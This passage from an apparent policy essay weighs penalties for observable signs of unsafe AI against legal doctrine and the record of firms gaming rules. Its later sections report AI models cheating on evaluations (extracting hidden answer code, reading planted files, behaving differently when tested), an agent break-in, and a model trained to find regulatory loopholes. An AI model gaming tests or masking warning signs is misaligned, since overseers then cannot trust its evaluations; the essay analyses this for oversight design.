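American courts have enforced a weaker requirement. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), police acting on an informer's tip searched the boot of a man's car and found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw, a knotted rope and drilling tools. He was convicted under a statute that made it a crime to possess, without a satisfactory explanation, anything that "reasonably may be employed in the commission of any crime". Bystranowski and Mungan describe how Judge Bazelon, on the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the conviction. He saw no "rational connection" between possessing the tools and the criminal intent that the statute presumed,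 since such tools have many lawful uses. He thought a legislature might, however, presume an illegal purpose from the possession of opium or lottery tickets.

The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Tot v. United States* (1943). *Leary v. United States* (1969) made the test more precise by requiring that the presumed fact be more likely than not to follow from the proved one. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the Court kept this test for inferences that jurors are free to reject and set a stricter one for presumptions they must accept. In the example, a presumption that any model with the sign is dangerous would be wrong 70 per cent of the time, so it would fail even the milder test. It would pass that test only if the sign appeared in fewer than about 4 per cent of safe models.

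Legislators can avoid the test by leaving danger out of the statute. If the offence is simply having a model that lies to its examiners, the court does not have to presume anything. The Supreme Court has sometimes let legislatures change what prosecutors must prove by drafting the statute carefully. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), it held that a state could not shift the burden of proof on a fact central to the defendant's guilt by calling it a matter of sentencing. But two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, it allowed New York to make people accused of murder prove that they had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the statute treated this as a defence. Moore's complaint about evasion therefore still applies even when a sign penalty is constitutional.

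### What a conviction condemns

On one influential view, punishment communicates to offenders and everyone else what the offender did wrong. If a court convicts a developer because its model lied, but the legislature's real concern was that the model might kill people, the message is misleading. The public hears that the company lied, and may dismiss this as trivial or assume that a court has found the model dangerous.

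In *Uncertainty and Condemnation*, Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki tested what people think proxy crimes are punished for. They recruited 426 Polish-speaking volunteers, mainly through social media. Of these, 208 were law students or graduates and 218 had no legal experience. Each volunteer read two invented cases. In one, a mayor accepts hunting weapons worth about 160,000 złoty from a businessman and leaves them out of his asset declarations. In the other, a man quarrelling with his brother over an inheritance carries an unlicensed pistol.

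The researchers randomly gave each volunteer one of three versions of each case. Two versions contained the same evidence of a serious crime, bribery in the mayor's case and attempted murder in the gun owner's. The prosecutor doubted that this evidence was strong enough, and charged the serious crime in one version and only the minor offence in the other. The third version contained no hint of a serious crime, and the prosecutor again charged the minor offence. In every version the prosecutor asked for the same prison term, three years for the mayor and five for the gun owner. Volunteers who convicted then set a sentence. The table shows the researchers' estimates for both cases together, with sentences in months.

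| Version | Conviction rate | Average sentence | Sentence from laypeople | Sentence from people with legal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crime suspected and charged | 27% | 36.6 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| Serious crime suspected, minor offence charged | 90% | 28.7 | 32.3 | 25.7 |
| Nothing else suspected, minor offence charged | 85% | 17.4 | 21.4 | 13.9 |

Changing the charge more than tripled the conviction rate on the same evidence. Legislators want this effect from a proxy crime, and Moore objects to it. The sentencing results are more troubling, because both groups added about 11 or 12 months to the punishment for the minor offence when they suspected a serious crime that nobody had proved.

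Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that laypeople tend to judge the charge on its own terms, while lawyers see it as a way to punish the suspected crime. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. When nothing else was suspected, people with legal training were about nine percentage points less likely to convict, a drop that was only just statistically significant, and laypeople showed no significant drop. But the difference between the two groups' drops was not significant, and the groups did not clearly differ in how they adjusted their sentences. The researchers think the effect may be larger outside Poland, because Polish lawyers are known for applying the letter of the law and the authorities there routinely enforce both of the minor offences.

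Officials who can choose the size of the fine for a lying model might do the same, and set a higher one when they suspect that the model is dangerous. The developer would then pay more because of a suspicion that was never brought as a charge it could contest.

### The stigma of a conviction

A conviction deters people partly because it disgraces them. If ordinary, law-abiding people can easily commit an offence, a conviction is weak evidence of bad character, and the threat of conviction becomes less of a deterrent to serious crimes too. Bystranowski and Mungan cite Husak's warning that criminal law with too many offences no longer separates "us" from "them".

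AI would be especially prone to this problem because it has few leading developers and they release models often. In the example, each safe model has a 10 per cent chance of showing the sign. If these chances are independent, a company that releases five safe models has a 41 per cent chance of at least one conviction. Customers would soon learn to ignore such convictions, including those of developers whose models were dangerous.

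The strength of the other objections depends on how the punished conduct relates to the real target. The table lists the three types of proxy crime that Bystranowski and Mungan distinguish, with a possible AI version of each and the objection that seems strongest against it.

| Relation to the real target | Existing example | Possible AI version | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes before it | Possessing burglary tools | A model lies in tests before release | The accused may never have done or planned anything wrong |
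| Comes after it | A polluter fails to keep environmental records | A developer deletes the logs of an alarming test | The state punishes a past wrong that it has not proved |
| Is the same offence without the element that is hard to prove | An official accepts a gift, with no proof of a favour in return | A developer gives a regulator a false safety report, with no proof that it knew | The missing element may be the one that made the act wrong |

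A developer that deletes its logs cannot easily claim to be blameless, because it chose to delete them and a regulator has good reason to insist on records. Its best complaint is that a heavy penalty would really be for whatever the logs contained. The objections about proof and condemnation both apply to the false report. The regulator does not have to prove that the developer knew the report was false, but the public will probably assume that it knew, just as people may assume that an official convicted of accepting a gift took a bribe. The lying model raises the problem of blame most clearly.

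### The case for a lower standard of proof

Consequentialists judge a rule by its results and do not think that every offence needs the same high standard of proof. Bystranowski describes a model by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow in which lowering the standard deters some harmful acts but also frightens some people away from harmless ones. The best standard is the one at which a further small reduction would do as much harm as good. It varies from one offence to another because it depends on how many people would change their behaviour and how much each abandoned act was worth.

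A higher standard of proof can even lead to more convictions of innocent people. Suppose that under a high standard, 1,000 people do something harmless that looks suspicious, and courts wrongly convict 1 per cent of them, or 10 people. Under a lower standard, all but 100 stop doing it, and courts wrongly convict 5 per cent of those who continue, or 5 people. The lower standard halves the number of wrongful convictions, but 900 people lose something they valued.

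Many retributivists would reject this trade because they think the state must be able to justify each conviction to the person it convicts, regardless of how many innocent people are punished overall. Bystranowski finds it troubling that they care so much about the risk to each defendant and so little about that overall number.

For AI, the consequentialist case depends on how large the possible harm is. Suppose that penalising a safe model costs society $50 million in delayed products, and that stopping a dangerous one prevents an expected $1 billion of damage. Penalising all 13.5 models (9.5 safe and 4 dangerous) then prevents $4 billion of damage at a cost of $475 million. But this assumes that the penalty stops the dangerous models. If their developers mask the sign instead, society still loses the $475 million and the damage isn't prevented.

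Doron Teichman, a legal scholar, observes that proxy crimes usually carry lighter sentences than the offences they stand in for, which matches the punishment to the strength of the evidence. If the right penalty for a model known to be dangerous were $100 million, a sign that is correct 30 per cent of the time would justify a penalty of $30 million. Developers of safe models would each pay less than the full penalty, but together they would still pay $285 million of the $405 million collected.

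Moore would ask why the state does not lower the standard of proof instead. Bystranowski reports two answers. First, a court would have to announce that a defendant was, say, 70 per cent likely to be guilty, which would undermine the belief that criminal law punishes only when guilt is known. Moore would presumably regard this answer as an admission. Second, judges and jurors are reluctant to convict on circumstantial evidence, even when it is strong. A proxy crime lets them base the verdict on something that witnesses or records can show directly.

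Another defence of some proxy crimes, which does not depend on their results, is that disobeying the state can be wrong in itself. A state cannot function unless people pay taxes, keep records and register certain businesses. Someone who knowingly refuses to do these things may wrong the citizens who comply, even if the refusal harms nobody. Anyone who rejects all proxy crimes must therefore explain what citizens owe the state and when disobeying it is wrong. This defence could justify penalising a developer that deletes its logs or refuses to let examiners in. It would not justify penalising a developer because its model lied, since the developer did not disobey anyone.

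### Do fines on companies need less justification?

A company cannot go to prison, and a civil fine is not a conviction. If criminal law requires blame because prison and disgrace are so serious, a regulator that only fines companies might be entitled to require less. Strict liability already makes blameless companies pay for accidents with dynamite, but that money goes to the victims of damage the companies caused, while a penalty for a harmless lie compensates nobody.

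Whether the punishment is fair also depends on the size of the fine. In the earlier model of a developer that could mask the sign, the penalty had to exceed $100 million before the developer made its system safer. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, a fine of $120 million is a little more than two days' revenue. Its shareholders bear the loss, and they chose to invest in a risky business, so the argument from lighter punishment is quite convincing here. It is much weaker for a developer with $80 million, because the fine would bankrupt the company and its employees would lose their jobs. If developers could mask the sign more effectively, the fine would have to be larger and would bankrupt more of them.

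Calling the fine civil also doesn't help the companies penalised by mistake. In the example, 13.5 developers would pay $120 million each, or about $1.6 billion in total, and $1.14 billion of that would come from developers with safe models. A civil fine could still carry a stigma, because an official finding that a company's model deceived its examiners could drive away customers and insurers whether a civil or criminal court made it. A regulator might welcome this as an extra deterrent, but it could not then defend the fine as free of stigma.

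The Supreme Court has set limits on financial penalties for proxy crimes. Customs officers caught a man named Bajakajian trying to fly abroad with more than $350,000 in undeclared cash, hidden in a suitcase with a false bottom. He said the money was to repay a loan, and nobody proved that it came from crime. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court held that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence of failing to report it. Bystranowski points out that the government could justify the full penalty only by proving that Bajakajian was laundering money, in which case it would not need the reporting offence.

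A regulator that fined a developer $120 million for a harmless lie would face the same difficulty, because only the danger it had not proved could justify such a large fine. The case does not settle the question for AI, because it concerned a criminal penalty on an individual, and a court might allow a larger penalty in a civil case against a large company.

The penalty would be easier to defend as a charge for risk than as a punishment. If a dangerous model does an expected $1 billion of damage, the average model with the sign does about $300 million, and one without it about $12 million. Car insurers similarly charge young drivers more, although most of them will not crash. But this defence needs estimates of danger that Weil doubted anyone could make. It also works better for a charge on releasing the model than for a fine on the lie, because a developer that thought the charge too high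 could choose not to release the model, just as a young driver can choose not to drive.

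## How have firms and AI developers gamed the measures that bind them?

Firms and governments have gamed binding rules in at least five ways. They have stayed just under a threshold, obeyed a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, performed well only when tested, split one activity into several, and avoided looking for the signs that a rule penalises. AI developers have gamed the rankings that affect their business in similar ways, and AI models now cheat on tests without anyone asking them to. Nobody has yet gamed a penalty for observable signs of unsafe AI, because none of the main AI laws fines a developer for such a sign alone.

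### Staying just under a threshold

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both high computing performance and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The links matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts how Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. The A800 had the same computing performance as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

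Nvidia obeyed the law, and the slower links made the chips somewhat less useful for training large models. But Chinese developers could still buy chips close to the best in the world, which the government had wanted to prevent. In October 2023, the Department extended the controls to the A800 and H800, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the new rule took effect in less than a week. The first correction had taken a year, but Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said that if a chip were redesigned around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, and in 2025 the government required a licence for that as well.

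A developer could game the compute thresholds in AI laws the same way. If duties begin at 10^26 operations, it could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 and have a model almost as capable as one trained at the threshold.

A threshold can also become less effective when nobody is trying to avoid it. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Part of the fall came from cheaper computing, which makes a compute threshold easier to cross. The rest came from more efficient methods, which let developers build an equally capable model with less computation and so stay below the threshold.

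### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a missile system that sent warheads into an orbital path but brought them down on their target before they completed an orbit. An object is not "in orbit" until it has circled the Earth at least once, so the system complied with the treaty. But it also allowed the Soviet Union to attack from space without alerting the American early-warning system, the kind of advantage that a ban on orbital weapons ought to rule out. The United States eventually extended its warning system to detect these missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to ban them explicitly.

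The state AI laws leave a similar gap because they mention only a model deceiving its developer. A company that left most of its testing to outside examiners would probably have fewer lies to report.

A product can fall outside a rule even when its maker has not tried to game the rule. In 1992, the US Congress required manufacturers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not apply, because the Rio copied music only from computers. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could escape the law by passing the music through a computer first. A regulator that sees only the finished product may be unable to tell whether the manufacturer designed it to avoid the rule or avoided the rule by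 chance.

### Performing well only under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads and measured their exhaust. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so a diesel car could meet the standard on the road.

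In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using the software in about 480,000 cars and said they emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

American law already prohibited this kind of software, so Volkswagen risked a penalty for hiding the pollution as well as for the pollution itself. The threat did not deter the company, perhaps because discovery seemed unlikely. The official test could not detect the cheating, and the researchers found the excess emissions only by measuring the cars on the road.

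AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to design their software to do this, but an AI developer could end up with such a model without intending to or even noticing.

One company's fraud cannot show how common gaming is. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) studied the carbon emission ratings of cars across the European Union, where manufacturers must keep the average rating of the cars they sell below a limit. Lubes'n'Greases' *Is Everyone Gaming the System?* reports that they compared manufacturers' fuel consumption claims with data on actual consumption from TravelCard, a Dutch company. Real emissions were much higher than in tests, and the gap grew sharply.

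*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, a summary of the study, interprets the widening gap as gaming in response to the policy. It relates the gap to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The gap is indirect evidence, since it does not show what any manufacturer did to its cars. But it covers an industry, and the emission limits were legal rules with money at stake, so this case is closer to a penalty on the observable signs of unsafe AI than most of the evidence about AI is.

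Reynaert and Sallee also simulated who gains and loses from gaming. A buyer who trusts a false rating may choose the wrong car, but gaming costs the manufacturer less than building a more efficient one, and some of the saving reaches the buyer as a lower price. Over a wide range of assumptions, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing the wrong car, even when they believed the false ratings. The people the rule exists to protect lose, because they suffer from the extra emissions whether or not they own a car. An AI developer's customers might likewise gain from masking if it brought them cheaper or earlier products, so a regulator should not rely on them to complain.

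### Splitting an activity into parts

American export controls on supercomputers failed because buyers could combine machines. In 1991, the controls covered any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link large numbers of ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept measuring single machines until 2006, nearly seven years after the limit had become of little use.

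A company can also split itself to isolate a liability. In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law that lets a company divide in two to move its liability for tens of thousands of talcum powder lawsuits into a new subsidiary. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy within days, which halted the lawsuits. A federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in January 2023 because the subsidiary could draw on its parent's money and so was not in financial distress. Courts also rejected two later attempts, but the first had already delayed the claimants for more than a year.

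This method especially threatens schemes that rely on damages. A developer that feared one of Weil's awards could put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with little money, unless the law required the subsidiary to carry insurance. California's SB 53 guards against a simpler version by including affiliates' revenue in the test for whether a developer is "large".

Developers could also divide the AI system into several agents, with one rewriting code and another dealing with customers. Under Hanson's scheme, damages double or triple with each condition that contributed to the harm. If a court assessed each agent separately, it would count fewer conditions for each. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more generally that companies may fragment or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid regulatory thresholds without making them much safer. This is plausible, but Paz offers no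 data on whether it happens.

### Not looking for the sign

American patent law gives companies a reason not to read patents. A court can triple the damages for wilful infringement, and a company that has never read a patent can more easily deny that it infringed it wilfully. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2003 that some companies did not read their competitors' patents for this reason. They missed useful technical knowledge and presumably infringed some patents that they could have avoided infringing if they had read them.

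Penalising AI developers for recorded lies would give them a similar reason not to test. Suppose a model lies in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the developer must pay $60 million if the developer's records contain a lie. A developer that runs 100 tests has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a lie, so it expects to pay $5.7 million. A developer that runs 5,000 tests on the same model is almost certain to find one, so it expects to pay $59.6 million, about ten times as much, because it tested more.

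One reply is that a developer cannot choose which incidents outsiders will discover. For example, Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents on its own. A developer that expects to be penalised for incidents others find has some reason to prevent all incidents, and it needs tests to do that. This reply is strongest for incidents that affect another company or the public, and weak for a lie that could be found only in the developer's own logs.

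### How developers have gamed AI rankings

A company that breaks an export control or emission limit, or infringes a patent, can lose money in court. The Outer Space Treaty bound governments and set no fine. The direct evidence about AI comes from rankings, research tests and a simulation, where a bad result damages a developer's reputation or loses it customers. This evidence is therefore only analogous to evidence about legal penalties, though it involves some of the same companies and the same kinds of measurement.

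Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that the AI industry and the press follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, with 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

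Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true level on average. Meta's versions presumably differed, so Meta may also have found one that really was better. But the site did not guarantee that the version in its ranking was the one customers could use.

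A developer could use the same method on a warning sign if the regulator relied on the developer's own tests. If each version of a model had a 20 per cent chance of lying in a test and the developer tested five versions, the chance that all five would lie would be only about one in 3,000. The developer would almost always have a clean result to report. If the regulator then ran a new test on the chosen version, the chance of a lie would again be 20 per cent.

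Developers can also train on material that resembles the test. Companies whose models appear on Chatbot Arena can collect the questions that people ask them, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. Singh and colleagues also trained models with different amounts of this data. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Such a model may be more useful to people who ask that kind of question, but its rank overstates how good it is at other things. If examiners' questions leaked into a model's training data, its record on lying could similarly overstate how honest it is when asked other questions.

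Chatbot Arena's own policy permitted the private testing. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclose that they began investigating because the site seemed to show one of their models too rarely.

### Models that cheat on their own tests

Meta itself decided how many versions to test, but a model may game a test without its developer intending it or wanting the result.

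METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses 228 software tasks, each rated by how long a professional engineer takes to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that a model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

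| How METR treats attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which makes the interval extremely wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

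The cheating improved the model's score on the task but did not clearly benefit OpenAI. METR's usual method gives the model no credit for cheating, and a regulator that counted it as success might conclude that the model was capable enough to need stricter controls. A law against masking that required proof of the developer's intent would therefore miss this kind of gaming.

METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because it had noticed some of it and OpenAI had reported more, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Training against a visible sign can hide the sign without changing the underlying behaviour. METR says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer of these signs, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Penalising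 the signs would give developers more reason to remove them, and METR does not think outsiders could tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model with fewer signs actually behaved better. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

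*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found cheating in all nine AI agents it tested. It gave each agent difficult assignments that called for honest work, but left an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Noticing the file is allowed, but reading it counts as cheating. Average cheating rates across ten categories of task ranged from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

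A regulator that measured cheating in only one category could be badly misled. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both scored 0 per cent on software engineering tasks, but GPT-6 Sol scored 72 per cent across all ten categories. A company could reduce cheating in the category the regulator watches and still sell a model that cheats on most other kinds of work.

The wording of a test also affects how often models cheat. When Phan and colleagues added a reminder such as "Don't cheat!", cheating rates often fell substantially, though not to zero. In a chess task, changing one sentence about the purpose of the game also reduced cheating sharply. A developer that could word its own tests could therefore discourage cheating during testing, while its customers would use the model without the reminder.

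Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less often than the others. The tests may therefore understate cheating by less than one might fear, at least for models that cheat openly. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

### Models that rediscover legal loopholes

Companies have traditionally needed lawyers to find loopholes in laws. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could find loopholes without being told to look for them.

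The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with rules and a way of scoring the outcome. Thirty-two came from real regulations in which people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed or tried to close. They removed the amendments, which they call patches, and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 settings contained invented loopholes, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into fictional worlds.

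The experiment then ran in rounds:

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote several plans.
2. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out what would happen and scored the result.
3. Plans that broke an existing patch earned nothing. The others earned more the better they scored, with a bonus for beating the previous best.
4. Training strengthened whatever had earned the most, and the researchers' system turned each successful loophole into a new patch that the model had to obey in the next round.

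After ten rounds, the model had rediscovered an average of 61.25 per cent of the historical loopholes. About 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched something in the answer key. Four other models trained in the same way rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent. Gemini-3-flash also judged which strategies matched, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

The headline figure overstates the effect of the training. When the researchers asked the untrained model for the same total number of plans, it found 53.75 per cent of the historical loopholes, so the training added 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model found 60.6 per cent, more than the trained model's 52.1 per cent. The historical loopholes are also publicly documented, and the model may have learned about some of them before the experiment. This should still concern regulators,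 because a company may need little more than an ordinary model and many attempts to find loopholes.

Despite the patches, the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each of the five settings where the researchers continued for 100 rounds. Its best scores mostly came early. Many later plans reused the same basic trick but described it in language closer to that of the patches. The patches often prohibited one form of the trick without addressing its cause. In four of the five settings, however, no plan passed the checks in the final round, so the accumulated patches may have been more effective than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

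The researchers also varied the penalties, which is more relevant to the case for large fines. They multiplied the points that a plan lost for bad outcomes, such as the suspension of a user's account, by zero to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on the total number the model found. This fits the earlier result that a larger penalty can fail when masking is cheap, although the penalties here were only points in a game. A real company also has to consider whether a judge would accept its reading of the law and whether its staff would cooperate.

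Liu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. A model simulated the institutions, and none of the most advanced commercial models was used to search for loopholes. The rules came from fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how a developer might find gaps in an AI safety law, though the developer would have better models and a strong reason to look. Liu and colleagues suggest that governments could use the same method to test a rule before it takes effect.

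### Weil's reply

A developer could avoid the damages Weil proposes by eliminating small incidents while leaving the large risk alone. When readers of his proposal raised this worry, Weil agreed that the prospect of liability might give companies strong reasons to do this. He added that the scheme can deter a large disaster only if it is associated with smaller, more likely incidents. He was not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about disasters without such associated incidents.

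He would address this by giving heavy weight to the elasticity in his formula, so that an injury brings a larger award if preventing it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore gains most by preventing the incidents most closely related to that risk.

The larger award does not help if masking is the cheapest way to prevent those incidents, because it then gives the developer a stronger reason to mask. Weil could reply that the elasticity depends on the most cost-effective precaution the developer could have taken, so it would be low in this case and the jury would award less. But the developer would then also have less reason to deal with the danger behind the incidents. The formula would shift the larger awards to other injuries whose prevention does reduce the danger, if there were any.

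A developer that masks well enough also benefits from the limit on what it can pay. Suppose, as before, that the uninsurable risk comes to $1 billion and that the developer should expect its system to cause $20 million in injuries, all with the same elasticity. If the injuries occur as expected, the punitive awards total $1 billion. Now suppose masking removes nearly all the injuries, leaving a 1 per cent chance of a single $2 million injury. The expected injury falls to $20,000, so if that patient is hurt, her punitive award under the formula is $100 billion. If the developer could pay in full, its expected payment would still be $1 billion. But if it and its insurer can pay only $10 billion between them, the expected payment falls to a tenth of that, $100 million, while the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

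## Should developers be told in advance which signs are penalised?

A regulator can publish which behaviour it penalises and how large the penalty is, while withholding the tasks that examiners will set. Some compromise is necessary because people should be able to find out what the law forbids before anyone punishes them for it, but a developer that knows exactly what examiners will look for can fix only that, or hide it.

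Suppose a statute fines developers for "deceptive behaviour" by a model. If the regulator announces that examiners will ask the model to repair a faulty program and then ask what it did, the developer can train the model to tell the truth about faulty programs. Without this announcement, the developer can't train for the test, but even a careful developer won't know whether its model complies.

### Notice of what is forbidden

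American courts hold that a law violates due process if it is too vague. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the US Supreme Court reasoned that companies should know what the law requires so that they can comply, and that officials need enough guidance to keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily.

The case began with swearing at two awards shows on Fox, in 2002 and 2003, and seven seconds of a woman's naked buttocks in an episode of *NYPD Blue* on ABC. Under 2001 guidance from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), brief and isolated material was less likely to count as indecent. In 2004, the FCC announced that a single swear word could count as indecent. It applied the new policy to the three earlier broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.24 million in total.

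The Court held that neither network had received fair notice. The government cited a 1960 decision in which the FCC had remarked that televising nudes might be illegal, but the Court did not think an isolated remark could support a fine of over $1 million. The government also argued that Fox had no complaint because the FCC had not fined it. The Court disagreed because the finding might damage Fox's reputation with audiences and advertisers, and the FCC could count it against Fox in a later case.

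An AI developer would have the same protection. If the regulator's guidance covered only repeated and elaborate lies, and examiners then caught a model in one short lie, the regulator could not reinterpret the statute and fine the developer for that lie. It could announce the new interpretation and apply it to later lies, because the Court left the FCC free to change its policy for the future. It would also need to give notice before making an official finding of deception that carried no fine but could still drive away the developer's customers.

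The phrase "deceptive behaviour" might be too vague even if the regulator never changed its interpretation. It could cover a model that bluffs at poker, plays a liar in a story, gives a wrong date by mistake or claims out of habit to have checked its work. A court might still uphold a penalty that used the phrase. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can read the law in advance and ask officials what it means. It also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that apply only to people who knew what they were doing. The last point would not help a sign penalty, since the developer may not have known that its model would lie. Developers might also argue that a model's answers are speech. Courts apply the vagueness rule more strictly to laws about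 speech, but they have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech.

The danger of arbitrary enforcement is probably greater. *The governance misspecification problem* describes how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Read literally, this covered anyone who shared a password with a partner or looked at social media at work. Before courts narrowed the Act, prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy. One appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". AI models make false statements every day, so a regulator that could fine any "deceptive behaviour" could fine almost any developer it disliked.

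A narrower definition would reduce both problems. The statute could cover only false statements to an examiner about what the model had just done, and only if the logs contradict them. It would then cover the lie about the repaired program but not the poker game.

### Notice of how large the penalty may be

In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. An Alabama jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court found even $2 million grossly excessive. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, an essay on a later case, recounts that the Court required fair notice of both the forbidden conduct and "the severity of the penalty that a State may impose". To decide whether an award is excessive, courts consider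 how reprehensible the conduct was and compare the award with the harm and with the civil fines for similar conduct.

The later case concerned an insurance company that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim. The Court voted six to three to reject punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation (opinion reproduced in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*). Oncidi (2003), in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell*, quotes the Court as saying that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation will satisfy due process, and that more than four times the compensation may be close to the limit. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* adds that the acceptable ratio may be lower where the compensation is already substantial. The opinion mentions a ratio of one to one for such cases.

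Most of the awards that Hanson's and Weil's formulas produced in the earlier examples would exceed these ratios:

| Award | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, spoiled vaccines, two conditions | $4m | $16m | 4 to 1 |
| Hanson, the same loss, all eight conditions | $4m | $1.28bn | 319 to 1 |
| Weil, patient whose chart the system misread | $2m | $33m | about 17 to 1 |
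| Weil, patient whom the system deceived | $2m | $167m | about 83 to 1 |

Courts can sometimes consider harm that did not happen, which ought to help a rule about near misses. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm must be to the plaintiff. Jurors may consider danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but they may not punish the defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the catastrophic risk in Weil's formula is to such people.

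Weil thinks legislation would help give AI companies notice of the punitive damages he proposes. If state courts adopted the damages without a statute, the Supreme Court would need to be satisfied that the companies had been adequately warned. He told Filan that a statute "putting the labs or the companies on notice" might meet much of the Court's concern, and that it was not clear the Constitution would then bar the damages.

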